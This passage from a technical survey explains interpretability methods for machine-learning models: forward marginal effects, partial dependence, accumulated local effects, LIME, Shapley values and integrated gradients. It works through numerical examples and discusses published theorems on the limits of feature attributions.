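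A forward effect records only the two ends of the step. To show whether the prediction moved steadily in between, Scholbeck and colleagues compare f along the step with a straight line that joins the ends:

non-linearity measure = 1 − (average squared gap between f and the line) / (average squared gap between f and its mean along the step)

Despite the name, high values mean that f is close to linear. At a value of 1, half the step produces half the effect. At 0 or below, the line describes f no better than a constant does. In the running example, the step in x2 from 0 to 1 scores 0.625, and half the step produces only a quarter of the effect. A step of 2 from −1 to 1 has an effect of zero and a score of −5, which indicates that the prediction changed along the way and returned to its starting value.

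The definition also covers steps in several features at once. In data on Boston housing districts, Scholbeck and colleagues lowered the crime rate and the concentration of nitrogen oxides together. In most districts, this raised the predicted house value by more than lowering the crime rate alone did. For a categorical feature, the step is a switch to another category. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) used *fmeffects*, an R package for these methods, to switch each dry day in a bike rental dataset to a rainy one. They left out the days that already had rain, because the switch would not change them.

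#### Steps that leave the data

The analyst has to choose the step size. One kilogram is a natural step for body weight, and one standard deviation is a common choice when no step is obvious. Larger steps are more likely to end where there was no training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a quadratic relationship with x between −5 and 5. Steps of 1 from points above 4 ended outside that range, and the effects at those points became irregular.

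In the running example, an observation with x2 = 1 would likewise move to 2, a value that never occurs, and the formula gives an increase of 12. Including these observations would raise the average effect of x2 from 0 to 4. Scholbeck and colleagues advise shortening such steps or dropping the observations.

With many features, it is hard to tell whether a step has moved an observation outside the region the data covers, because each feature can stay within its own range while the combination never occurs. Scholbeck and colleagues describe a test that draws artificial points uniformly over the feature ranges and trains a classifier to distinguish them from real observations. If the classifier labels the end point of a step as artificial, the model is probably extrapolating there. But as the number of features grows, the artificial points become too sparse for this test.

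### Averages for everyone and averages for groups

The average marginal effect is the mean of the individual effects:

average effect of xj = (1/n) · Σ [ f(xi with xj + h in place of xj) − f(xi) ]

With h = 1 and steps outside the data excluded, the average effect is 2 for x1 and 0 for both x2 and x3. For x2, the two remaining steps cancel. Statisticians also report the effect at the means, which sets every feature to its average before taking the step. All averages are 0 in the example, so the effect at the means is +4 for x2. The artificial observation it describes may not resemble any real one.

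Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarising a non-linear model with one average. They compute the forward effect for each observation, then fit a regression tree that predicts these effects from the features. Each leaf groups observations with similar effects, and the mean effect in a leaf is a conditional average marginal effect. For x2, the tree splits once at 0, giving an effect of −4 for observations below 0 and +4 for the rest. For x3, whose effect equals x1, the tree splits on x1 into groups with effects of −1, 0 and +1.

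When Scholbeck and colleagues added one room per dwelling in the Boston data, the predicted house value rose by 5.43 thousand dollars on average. The relative spread of the effects (their standard deviation divided by their mean) was 0.68. In one group of 113 districts, the average was 6.79 and the relative spread fell to 0.31. Grouping helped less when they lowered the crime rate by 5. The relative spread was 0.32 overall. Two groups had averages of 1.37 and 1.49 with almost no spread, but a third, with high crime rates, had an average of 0.86 and a relative spread of 0.65. The three groups contain only 106 of the 506 districts, presumably because the crime rate elsewhere is too low to fall by 5.

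They also give a 95 percent confidence interval for each group, such as 0.65 to 1.07 for the third one. The interval reflects how much the effects vary between observations when the model and the groups are held fixed. Retraining the model could change the effects. Löwe and colleagues also list unstable trees among the method's limitations, so a slightly different sample could change the groups.

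#### Comparison with LIME

LIME, which the next section explains, describes a single prediction by fitting a linear surrogate near the observation and reporting its coefficients. Scholbeck and colleagues object that the results depend on settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood, which are much harder to interpret than a step of one year in age. Because LIME uses random samples, its coefficients can also change between runs on the same observation, whereas a forward effect with a fixed step is always the same. Both methods can be misleading where the prediction function is strongly curved, which is why forward effects come with the non-linearity measure.

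This comparison is supported by argument, without an experiment that tests both methods. The argument is convincing when the user has a particular change in mind. A user without one still has to choose which features to change and by how much, so LIME's summary of the neighbourhood may be the more natural starting point.

#### Simulations with a known function

Scholbeck and colleagues also tested forward effects on a function that equals x for negative x and 5·sin(2x) otherwise, with a step of 2. From x = −3, the effect is 2, and because the function is straight over that step, a step of 1 has half the effect. From x = 1, the prediction falls by 5.9, and the measure indicates strong non-linearity. Halving that effect would give the wrong result for a step of 1, which lowers the prediction by 8.3 from the same point.

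They then added noise to the data and trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of model. Its predictions resembled the true function but also followed some of the noise, so the straight part no longer looked straight. Forward effects therefore describe the process that generated the data only if the model describes it too. In further simulations, adding a second feature as a separate term did not change the effects of the first. When the two features were multiplied together, the effects of the first varied with the value of the second, and the regression tree used the second feature to form the groups.

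### One curve per observation and their average

A forward effect covers one step. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve covers the whole range of a feature for one observation. The analyst sets xj to each value v on a grid, keeps the observation's other features and records the prediction:

ICE of observation i at v = f(v, other features of observation i)

The vertical distance between two points on the curve is a change in the prediction, and if one of the points is the observation's actual value, it is a forward marginal effect. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves:

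PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, other features of observation i)

To compute it, the software overwrites the whole column of xj with v, predicts all n rows, averages the predictions and moves on to the next grid value. In the running example, the result is 8/3 + 2·v for x1, 4·v² for x2 and 8/3 for x3. Up to constants, these are the curves of the best additive fit from the previous section, as happens when features are independent.

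The partial dependence of x3 is flat, but each observation's ICE curve has a slope equal to that observation's value of x1. Between x3 = −1 and x3 = 1, the prediction rises by 2 for a third of the observations, falls by 2 for another third and stays constant for the rest. A reader who sees only the average would wrongly conclude that x3 has no effect. Plotting the ICE curves together with their average makes these differences visible.

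Average marginal effects and partial dependence can also disagree. The partial dependence of x2 rises by 4 between 0 and 1 because it is calculated by moving every observation from 0 to 1. The average effect of a step of 1 is zero because each observation starts from its own value, and half of the usable observations start at −1. The two agree in general only if f is linear in the feature.

Regional methods split the data so that the ICE curves within each group have similar shapes. A split on x1 replaces the flat curve of x3 with three straight lines of slope −1, 0 and 1. Löwe and colleagues point out that forming these groups is easier with forward effects, because an ordinary regression tree can predict a single number per observation but not a whole curve. Both approaches produce more output, and the groups can differ by feature. The natural groups for x3 depend on x1, and those for x1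 on x3, so a model with 100 features may need 100 different partitions, each with several curves or averages.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Like shuffling, overwriting a column can create rows that never occur. To compute the partial dependence at a height of 150 cm in data on children, we set every child's height to 150 cm, including the two-year-olds', and average the predictions. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that such rows can badly distort the curve, because flexible models make unreliable predictions far from their training data.

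One fix is to average the predictions only over observations whose feature value is already close to v, which gives a marginal plot. This plot stays within the data but mixes the effects of correlated features. Taller children are usually older, so a marginal plot for height would include the effect of age.

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which average changes in the prediction instead of its level. The computation for a feature xj has four steps:

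1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals with boundaries z0, z1, …, zK, usually so that each contains about the same number of observations.
2. For each observation in interval k, predict once with xj set to the upper boundary and once with xj set to the lower one, keep the other features as they are, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the left end to the interval that contains v, and subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

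As a formula, where nk is the number of observations in interval k:

ALE(v) = Σ over k up to v of (1/nk) · Σ over i in interval k of [ f(zk, others of i) − f(zk−1, others of i) ] − constant

Each observation moves only to the edges of its own interval, so the model never has to make a prediction for a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall. Both predictions in a pair use the same age, so any separate effect of age cancels in the difference. The height of the curve is in the units of the prediction. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies the method, with 20 intervals per feature, to a survival model and plots the curves in log relative hazard, where a rise of 0.693 means the predicted hazard doubles.

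Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, compare the three curves on a small example. The feature x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 always equals x1. The model is f = 1 − x1 − x2 as long as x1 + x2 is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. The slopes of the curves for x1 are:

| Curve | Slope at x1 = 0.25 | Slope at x1 = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Marginal plot | −2 | 0 |
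| Accumulated local effects | −1 | 0 |
| Slope of f in x1 at the observed points | −1 | 0 |

Partial dependence shows an effect at 0.75, where the model is flat for every real observation, because it includes combinations such as x1 = 0.75 with x2 = 0.1. The marginal plot doubles the effect at 0.25 because x2 changes along with x1.

Fitted models show the same pattern. Apley simulated 200 observations of two nearly equal features, with the outcome x1 + x2², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while partial dependence was far off because it relied on the tree's predictions in regions without data. In 50 repetitions with neural networks and noisy outcomes, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful.

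ALE still describes how the model responds to one feature at a time. If f = x1 − x2 and x2 is a copy of x1, the ALE curve of x1 has slope 1, the same as the coefficient of x1 in f, while the additive surrogate's curve is flat.

Interactions remain a problem for any single curve. In the running example, the ALE curve of x3 is as flat as its partial dependence, because the average of x1 is zero at every value of x3. When the interacting features are correlated, the two methods give different curves. Apley considers f = x1·x2 for standard normal features with correlation ρ. The slope in x1 is x2, which averages ρ·z among observations with x1 = z. Accumulating these slopes gives the ALE curve ρ·(x1² − 1)/2 (Apley's 2016 text has twice this value), whereas the partial dependence is zero everywhere. With positive ρ, the ALE curve is U-shaped although f is linear in x1 for every observation. It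 correctly shows that slopes tend to be positive for observations with high x1 and negative for those with low x1, but a reader could easily mistake it for a quadratic effect of x1 alone. Apley thinks the choice between the two curves matters little here, because with a strong interaction neither should be read without a plot of the two features' joint effect.

### Model evaluations and gradients

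ALE needs two predictions per observation and feature, however fine the intervals are. Partial dependence needs one per observation, feature and grid value. As Apley points out, a grid of 50 values therefore makes partial dependence 25 times as expensive for single features and 625 times for pairs. The last column of the table uses 1,000 observations, 100 features and 50 grid values:

| Method | Model evaluations for all features | Example |
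|---|---|---|
| Forward effects for every observation | n·(p + 1) | 101,000 |
| Forward effects at the means | p + 1 | 101 |
| ICE curves and partial dependence | n·p·K | 5,000,000 |
| ALE | 2·n·p | 200,000 |
| DALE | n, each with its gradient | 1,000 |
| Partial dependence for all pairs | n·K²·p·(p − 1)/2 | 12.4 billion |
| ALE for all pairs | 4·n·p·(p − 1)/2 | 19.8 million |

Forward effects and ALE take fewer model evaluations than permutation importance with ten shuffles, which takes 1,001,000 for the same data. The non-linearity measure adds several evaluations per observation and feature because it needs predictions along the step. Conditional averages require no further evaluations, since the regression tree uses effects already computed.

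The DALE method of Gkolemis and colleagues removes the factor p for models with usable derivatives, such as neural networks. It replaces each difference in the ALE formula with the slope at the observation itself, multiplied by the width Δ of the intervals:

DALE(v) = Δ · Σ over k up to v of (1/nk) · Σ over i in interval k of ∂f/∂xj at xi − constant

Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, computes the slopes in all p features in a single pass, which takes about as much computation as a prediction. After n passes, the slopes form a table with n rows and p columns. The analyst can compute all p curves by averaging and adding these slopes, and can change the number of intervals without running the model again.

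Gkolemis and colleagues tested both methods on 100,000 observations and a network with six hidden layers. ALE took almost a minute for 20 features and 15 minutes for 100, while DALE took a few seconds in each case. DALE's speed advantage disappears with few features. On hourly bike rentals, DALE took 1.17 seconds for one feature and ALE took 0.85, but for 11 features DALE took 1.39 seconds and ALE took 10.9.

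DALE also never moves an observation, which matters when intervals are wide. In the bike data, where the effect of the hour of day changes quickly, Gkolemis and colleagues took the curve with 200 intervals as the reference and measured the squared error relative to its variance. With 15 intervals, the error was 0.83 for ALE and 0.09 for DALE. Narrowing the intervals does not always help, because each then contains few observations and the averages become noisy. In a simulation with a very noisy effect, both methods failed with 50 intervals, while DALE was accurate with five.

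However, because DALE uses derivatives, its curves would all be flat for a random forest, whose slopes are all zero. DALE is also biased when the slope changes within an interval. In the running example, an interval from −1 up to 0 contains only observations with x2 = −1, where the slope is −8, so DALE estimates a fall of 8, but the prediction falls by only 4. This error would be much smaller if the observations were spread over the whole interval.

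### From a curve to one number

A model with a hundred features has a hundred effect curves, more than most people will study. Several papers therefore propose summarising each curve with a single number, but most of these numbers don't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, define the impact of a numerical feature as the average absolute height of its partial dependence curve, measured from the curve's value at the left end:

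impact of xj = average over the distinct values v of | PD(v) − PD(smallest value) |

The result is in the units of the outcome. A second version weights each value by how often it occurs. Both versions take absolute values, so they lose the sign.

Measuring from the left end of the curve makes a feature's impact depend on the direction in which the feature is recorded. For the outcome x1² + x2 + 100, with both features between 0 and 3, Parr and colleagues calculate that x1 has twice the impact of x2. If someone records 3 − x1 instead of x1, the curve starts at its highest point and the ratio becomes 4 to 1, although the relationship hasn't changed. For categories, which have no left end, Parr and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the average of the curve.

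They aim to describe the data, not a particular model. They had found that four models of the Boston data gave clearly different importance rankings. Their software therefore estimates the curves directly from the outcomes. It uses a decision tree to group observations with similar values of the other features, then compares outcomes within each group. In the worst case, the computation grows with p·n². The software took 13 seconds for 30,000 apartment listings with 20 features, and 76 seconds for 30,000 flights with 17 features, six of them categorical.

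Parr and colleagues tested the method by ranking the features of four datasets and training models on the top few. The rankings were competitive with those from established methods. For bulldozer auction prices, a random forest that used only their top feature had about half the error of one that used the top feature from model-based methods. These tests check the order of the features but not whether the sizes are right, and they cannot test the direction because the method does not report one.

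In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) use the variance of the ALE curve, which also has no sign. Since this variance is zero for a feature like x3, they add a version that includes interactions. It keeps the individual differences in each interval separate and joins them across intervals into many curves, for instance by connecting the smallest difference in each interval, then the second smallest, and so on. The total importance is the variance over all these curves. Random noise in a model such as a random forest can inflate it, because joining the smallest differences together and the largest together exaggerates the curves' spread. Joining differences from points where the other features are similar instead reduces this inflation.

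Okoli (2023), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, proposes two further summaries. The ALE deviation is the average absolute height of the centred curve. The ALE range consists of its lowest and highest points, which have signs but do not indicate which feature values produce them. The running example allows a comparison of all these summaries:

| Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 | If x1 is replaced by −x1 |
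|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a step of +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | changes to −2 |
| Impact (Parr and colleagues) | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | same |
| ALE deviation (Okoli) | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0 | same |
| ALE range (Okoli) | −2 to 2 | −2.67 to 1.33 | 0 to 0 | same |
| Variance of the ALE curve (Zhu and Apley) | 2.67 | 3.56 | 0 | same |
| Total importance with interactions (Zhu and Apley) | 3.11 | 3.56 | 0.44 | same |

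The average effect is the only summary that changes when a feature's effect changes direction, and the only one that gives zero for x2. Only the total importance detects x3. For these independent features, the total importance is exactly half the permutation importance, so it adds no information about direction to the scores from the first section.

Okoli describes a 2023 proposal by Messner for reporting the sign of an effect without hiding curves that change direction. It first measures the strength of the effect, then tests whether the curve moves consistently in one direction, and reports that direction only if it does. For the running example, it would report "up" for x1 and no direction for x2. It would still miss x3, whose average curve is flat.

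Summaries without a sign are also never exactly zero in practice, because chance keeps every curve from being perfectly flat. Okoli fitted an additive model to mathematics scores between 2 and 20 and included a feature of random numbers. The random feature had an ALE deviation of 0.36 points, compared with 0.38 for whether a school was public or Catholic and 1.06 for the pupils' average socioeconomic status. Without the random feature for comparison, a reader could mistake the type of school for a real influence on the scores. Okoli recommends using such features to find out how large a deviation chance alone can produce, and refitting the model on resampled data when the dataset is small.

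## Signed contributions to a single prediction: LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

A doctor who sees a patient's risk score usually wants to know which features produced it, and an average effect over thousands of other patients may not apply. Local attribution methods, the best known of which are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, assign one signed number to each feature of a single observation. Their results look similar on a bar chart, but the signs mean different things. A positive LIME coefficient means that a small increase in the feature would raise the prediction. A positive Shapley value or integrated gradient means that the feature's current value raises the prediction relative to a baseline, and a further increase could still lower it.

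### A linear surrogate around one observation

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. In its simplest form, it describes the model near an observation x in three steps:

1. Draw random points z near x, for example from a normal distribution centred on x.
2. Run the model on each point.
3. Fit a linear function to the predictions, with a penalty on large coefficients, and report the coefficients.

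The fit solves

minimise [ average over z of (f(z) − b0 − Σ bj·zj)² ] + λ·Σ bj²

Each coefficient bj is in units of the prediction per unit of the feature and approximates the slope of f near x. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3, the slopes at the observation (1, 1, −1) are 2 + x3 = 1 for x1, 8·x2 = 8 for x2 and x1 = 1 for x3. With many random points and no penalty, LIME returns exactly these slopes, whatever the width of the normal distribution, because f has no terms above the second degree. The width does matter for f = x³. At x = 0 the slope is 0, but LIME returns 3 if the points have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.03 if it is 0.1.

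For text, LIME deletes words at random instead of shifting numbers, so a coefficient compares a word's presence with its absence.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players and the prediction as the proceeds. It needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected prediction when only the features in a subset S have their observed values. The Shapley value of feature j averages what j adds to every subset of the other features:

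φj = Σ over S without j of [ |S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. With these weights, the formula gives the average change in the expected prediction when j is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Computing this exactly requires v for all 2^p subsets, so software usually estimates it when there are many features.

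Shapley proved that his is the only rule with these four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

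None of the four concerns what happens to the prediction when a feature moves away from its current value.

At (1, 1, −1), the running example predicts 5, and the average prediction is 8/3, so the Shapley values must add up to 7/3. Each term of f can be divided separately:

- The term 2·x1 is 2 and averages 0, which gives x1 a contribution of 2.
- The term 4·x2² is 4 and averages 8/3, which gives x2 a contribution of 4/3.
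- The term x1·x3 is −1. Its expected value stays at 0 until both features have appeared, so whichever appears second gets the whole −1. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets −1/2.

The results are 3/2 for x1, 4/3 for x2 and −1/2 for x3. The attribution for x3 is negative because x3 is below its mean, at a point where low values reduce the prediction. Raising x3 from −1 to 0 raises the prediction from 5 to 6, so the negative attribution does not mean that a lower x3 would give a higher prediction.

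The same thing happens in a linear model, where

φj = bj·(xj − mean of xj)

Suppose the coefficient of age is 0.4 mmHg per year and the mean age is 50. Age gets an attribution of +4 mmHg for a 60-year-old and −4 mmHg for a 40-year-old, although one more year raises the prediction for both. Främling's "influence" depends on a baseline in the same way.

#### Two ways to remove a feature

The value function has to specify what happens to the features outside S. The marginal version draws their values from the data without regard to the features in S:

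v(S) = average of f(observed values in S, random values elsewhere)

The conditional version averages the predictions only over cases that share the observed values in S:

v(S) = average of f(X) given that X matches x in S

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, as they are in the running example. Otherwise even the signs can differ. Take f = 3·x1 − x2, where x2 is an exact copy of x1 and both average zero. At (1, 1), the prediction is 2:

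| Value function | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −1 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 |

The marginal version recovers the coefficients but, like permutation importance, relies on rows that never occur. The conditional version splits the prediction equally between the two features, because the value of either one determines the other and so gives an expected prediction of 2. This gives x2 a positive attribution although its coefficient is −1. For the same reason, a feature that the model doesn't use can get a nonzero conditional attribution if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

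Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the marginal one in their experiments because it is easier to compute. Most software also uses the marginal version, which is what "Shapley value" means below.

The substitute values can also distort the direction of an attribution in text models. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examined a classifier that labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu ranks "plot" as the second-strongest evidence for that label, after "confusing". But when the last word is "brief", the model gives the negative label a probability of 0.03 with "plot" as the first word and 0.51 with the substitute "practice". This comparison makes "plot" look like evidence for a positive review, because "practice" is itself evidence for a negative one. Lu corrects this by giving more weight to substitutes that carry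 little information about the label.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 for neural networks and other models with usable slopes. The method compares the observation x with a single baseline input x′, such as all zeros or a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope in each feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

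attribution of xj = (xj − xj′) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xj at x′ + α·(x − x′) dα

Software replaces the integral with an average over, say, 20 points on the line, at a cost of one gradient pass per point.

In the running example, the line from zero to (1, 1, −1) consists of the points (α, α, −α). The slope in x1 is 2 − α, which averages 3/2. The slope in x2 is 8·α, which averages 4. The slope in x3 is α, which averages 1/2, and multiplying by the change of −1 gives −1/2. The attributions 3/2, 4 and −1/2 add up to 5, the difference between the prediction and f(0, 0, 0) = 0.

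| Feature | Observed value | LIME coefficient | Shapley value | Integrated gradient from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| x2 | 1 | 8 | 4/3 | 4 |
| x3 | −1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Sum | | | 7/3 | 5 |

Integrated gradients assigns x2 a contribution of 4, while its Shapley value is 4/3, because 4·x2² is 0 at the zero baseline but averages 8/3 over the data. If the baseline for x2 were −1, its integrated gradient would be 0, since 4·x2² has the same value at −1 and 1. The two methods can differ even when they use the same single baseline. For f = x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

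The integrated gradients attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) if the slopes of f are continuous, and under some weaker conditions. They do not add up to this difference for tree models, because the slopes are zero and every feature would get an attribution of zero.

### Equal attributions for opposite effects

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further knowledge of the model, inferring from a positive attribution that more of the feature would raise the prediction can be no better than guessing. Users often make this inference.

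In their set-up, a user sees the attribution of feature j for an observation x. The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model when xj moves by up to δ and the other features stay fixed. The prediction might rise with xj, for instance, or fall. The user can apply any rule that takes the attribution as its input. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the rising behaviour, that it gives the correct answer. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models with the falling behaviour. The theorem states that

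specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 1/2 and 1/2, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. Linearity means that if f is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own curve were the whole model. Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients for suitably smooth models, but LIME does not.

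The theorem also makes two assumptions about the data and the model. The baseline must include feature values outside the interval of interest, as an all-zero baseline usually does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, meet this requirement because they can represent any continuous function made of straight pieces. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which do not meet the requirement.

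The proof uses the fact that, for a one-feature curve, the two properties leave only one possible attribution:

attribution of xj = fj(xj) − average of fj over the baseline

The average depends on values of fj far from the observation. Changing the curve there can produce any attribution, even if the curve near xj stays the same. For example, suppose the observation is x = 1, the baseline is x = 0 and the interval of interest runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Model A is the straight line 2 − x. Model B falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then rises with a slope of 1. Both models predict 2 at the baseline and 1 at the observation, so the attribution is −1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 lowers model A's prediction and raises model B's.

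Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so the theorem does not give the share of wrong signs in ordinary use. To estimate that share, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a much simpler class of models, f = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They took the observation x = 1 and a baseline over which xⁿ has an average, m, between 1/2 and 1. If the baseline also has mean zero, the attribution is a·(1 − m) − 1 and the slope is n·a − 1. The attribution is positive when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), which is more than 2, while the slope is positive when a exceeds 1/n, which is at most 1/2. The signs therefore disagree whenever a lies between 1/2 and 2, which happens with probability 29 percent.

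They state the result as a disagreement of more than 25 percent, but their proposition omits the zero-mean condition that the proof uses. Without that condition, the signs could disagree much less often. With n = 2 and a baseline that has a mean of 0.8 and a mean square of 0.7, they would disagree in only about 6 percent of cases.

#### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether real models behave better than the theorem allows. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test observations. They then changed each numerical feature, or each of ten sampled pixels, by up to 10 percent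 of its range in both directions and recorded the predictions.

These predictions gave the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature leads to a higher average prediction than lowering it, and whether the prediction is unusually sensitive to the feature. The test compared the signed attribution with a threshold to judge direction, and used its absolute value to judge sensitivity. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, gradients averaged over nearby points and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method was reliable on images.

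The poor results for direction have a simpler explanation than the theorem. The test ignored whether the feature was above or below its baseline. Attributions would therefore do poorly even for a linear model, where bj·(xj − mean) is positive for about half of the observations whatever the sign of bj. The test shows that the sign of an attribution is unreliable by itself, but the attribution and the baseline together might reveal more. The choice of baseline may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, which was the mean of the tabular features. No observation lies below the minimum, so the attribution has the same sign as the average slope. This objection doesn't apply to the sensitivity question, where Shapley values and integrated gradients also did poorly.

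The experiments may also make LIME look worse than it is. The paper defines LIME's linear function without an intercept b0, so the coefficients have to account for the level of the predictions as well as the slopes. With the paper's settings (a variance of 0.1 and λ = 1), this version would give x3 in the running example a coefficient of −1.05, although the slope is 1.

### Replies to the theorem

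One reply is that attributions serve a different purpose. They divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and the theorem doesn't show that they do this incorrectly. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as the value function and the baseline, and they propose a checklist of ten items to report with it.

People do use attributions to predict the effect of changing a feature. In a 2021 analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the relative risk of death. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an inference that Shapley values do not support in general, though they do not show that the conclusion was wrong in that case.

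Another reply is that in an additive model, each Shapley value equals the height of the feature's centred curve. If we plot one feature's Shapley values for many observations, the difference between two points is therefore the exact change in the prediction. In the running example, the Shapley value of x2 is 4/3 at −1, −8/3 at 0 and 4/3 at 1, so the plot shows a fall of 4 followed by a rise of 4. A single Shapley value still doesn't determine the slope, because 4/3 occurs at both −1 and 1, where the slopes are −8 and 8. Models A and B above are also additive, since each has only one feature.

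The most practical reply is to run the model again. A forward marginal effect answers the question about a particular step with one extra evaluation. To find out whether the prediction responds anywhere within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate the model at n random points. If the prediction cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, this test detects a response of at least ε with probability

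1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations detect a response to one feature with a probability of 92 percent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90 percent.

For sufficiently small changes, the gradient provably gives the right answer too, but these changes can be too small to be useful. For example, the slope of the function x + 0.01·sin(1000·x) ranges from −9 to 11, yet increasing x by more than 0.02 always raises the function's value.

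Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this objection into a general theory. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. Gradients are informative about linear functions, because the gradient and the prediction together determine a linear function completely. They are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable and bounded, because a tiny local change to such a function can produce any gradient. Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. To learn something from either kind of explanation, a user needs to know beforehand that the model is simple, or receive further information with the explanation.

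### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's provider supply this information. Its main example for Shapley values is a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a Shapley value of −0.22. A doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values, and most patients near that age do have values between about −0.3 and −0.1. Since the values are higher for older patients, the doctor might also conclude that the predicted risk rises with age.

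That conclusion can be wrong if the model has interactions. For one patient, Günther and colleagues show that the Shapley values for age rise among similar patients, but the prediction falls when only the patient's age increases. A small formula has the same property. Let f = 2·x3 − 3·x1·x3, where the features are independent and average zero. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the Shapley value of x3 is 2·x3 − 1.5·x1·x3. For observations with x1 = 1:

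| x3 | Shapley value of x3 | Shapley value of x1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The Shapley value of x3 rises by 1 while the prediction falls by 2. The Shapley value of x1 falls by 3, although x1 did not change. In this case, comparing x3 with its baseline does not show the direction of its effect either. At x3 = 1, x3 is above its mean and its attribution is positive, but raising it lowers the prediction.

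An explanation card shows when this happens. It defines a region around the patient from the 50 nearest observations and plots their Shapley values against the feature, with a fitted curve. For every observation in the region, the software also changes the feature, predicts again and records how much the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest of these changes. The doctor can read the curve as an approximate effect of age if the lines are close together, but the card includes a warning against doing so if they are far apart.

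The dotted lines are calculated in the same way as individual conditional expectation curves, so the card uses repeated predictions to check the attributions. A user who only wants to know the direction of a feature's effect could look at those predictions and skip the Shapley values.

Günther and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of approximating f with an additive model within the region. Suppose that, for each of the p features, the variance in its Shapley value that the feature itself doesn't explain is at most ε there. The mean squared error of the approximation is then at most p²·ε. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 with 10 features but 10 with 100 features, which is useless for a model that predicts probabilities.

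They design similar cards for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision. In one example, a bank tells an applicant that savings of 100 German marks would secure a loan. The card also states that any larger amount would work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

### Exact Shapley values that miss the decisive feature

Estimation error is not the cause of these problems. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, compute exact values for a model with two binary features and four equally likely inputs. With one choice of its parameter, the model is:

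| x1 | x2 | Prediction |
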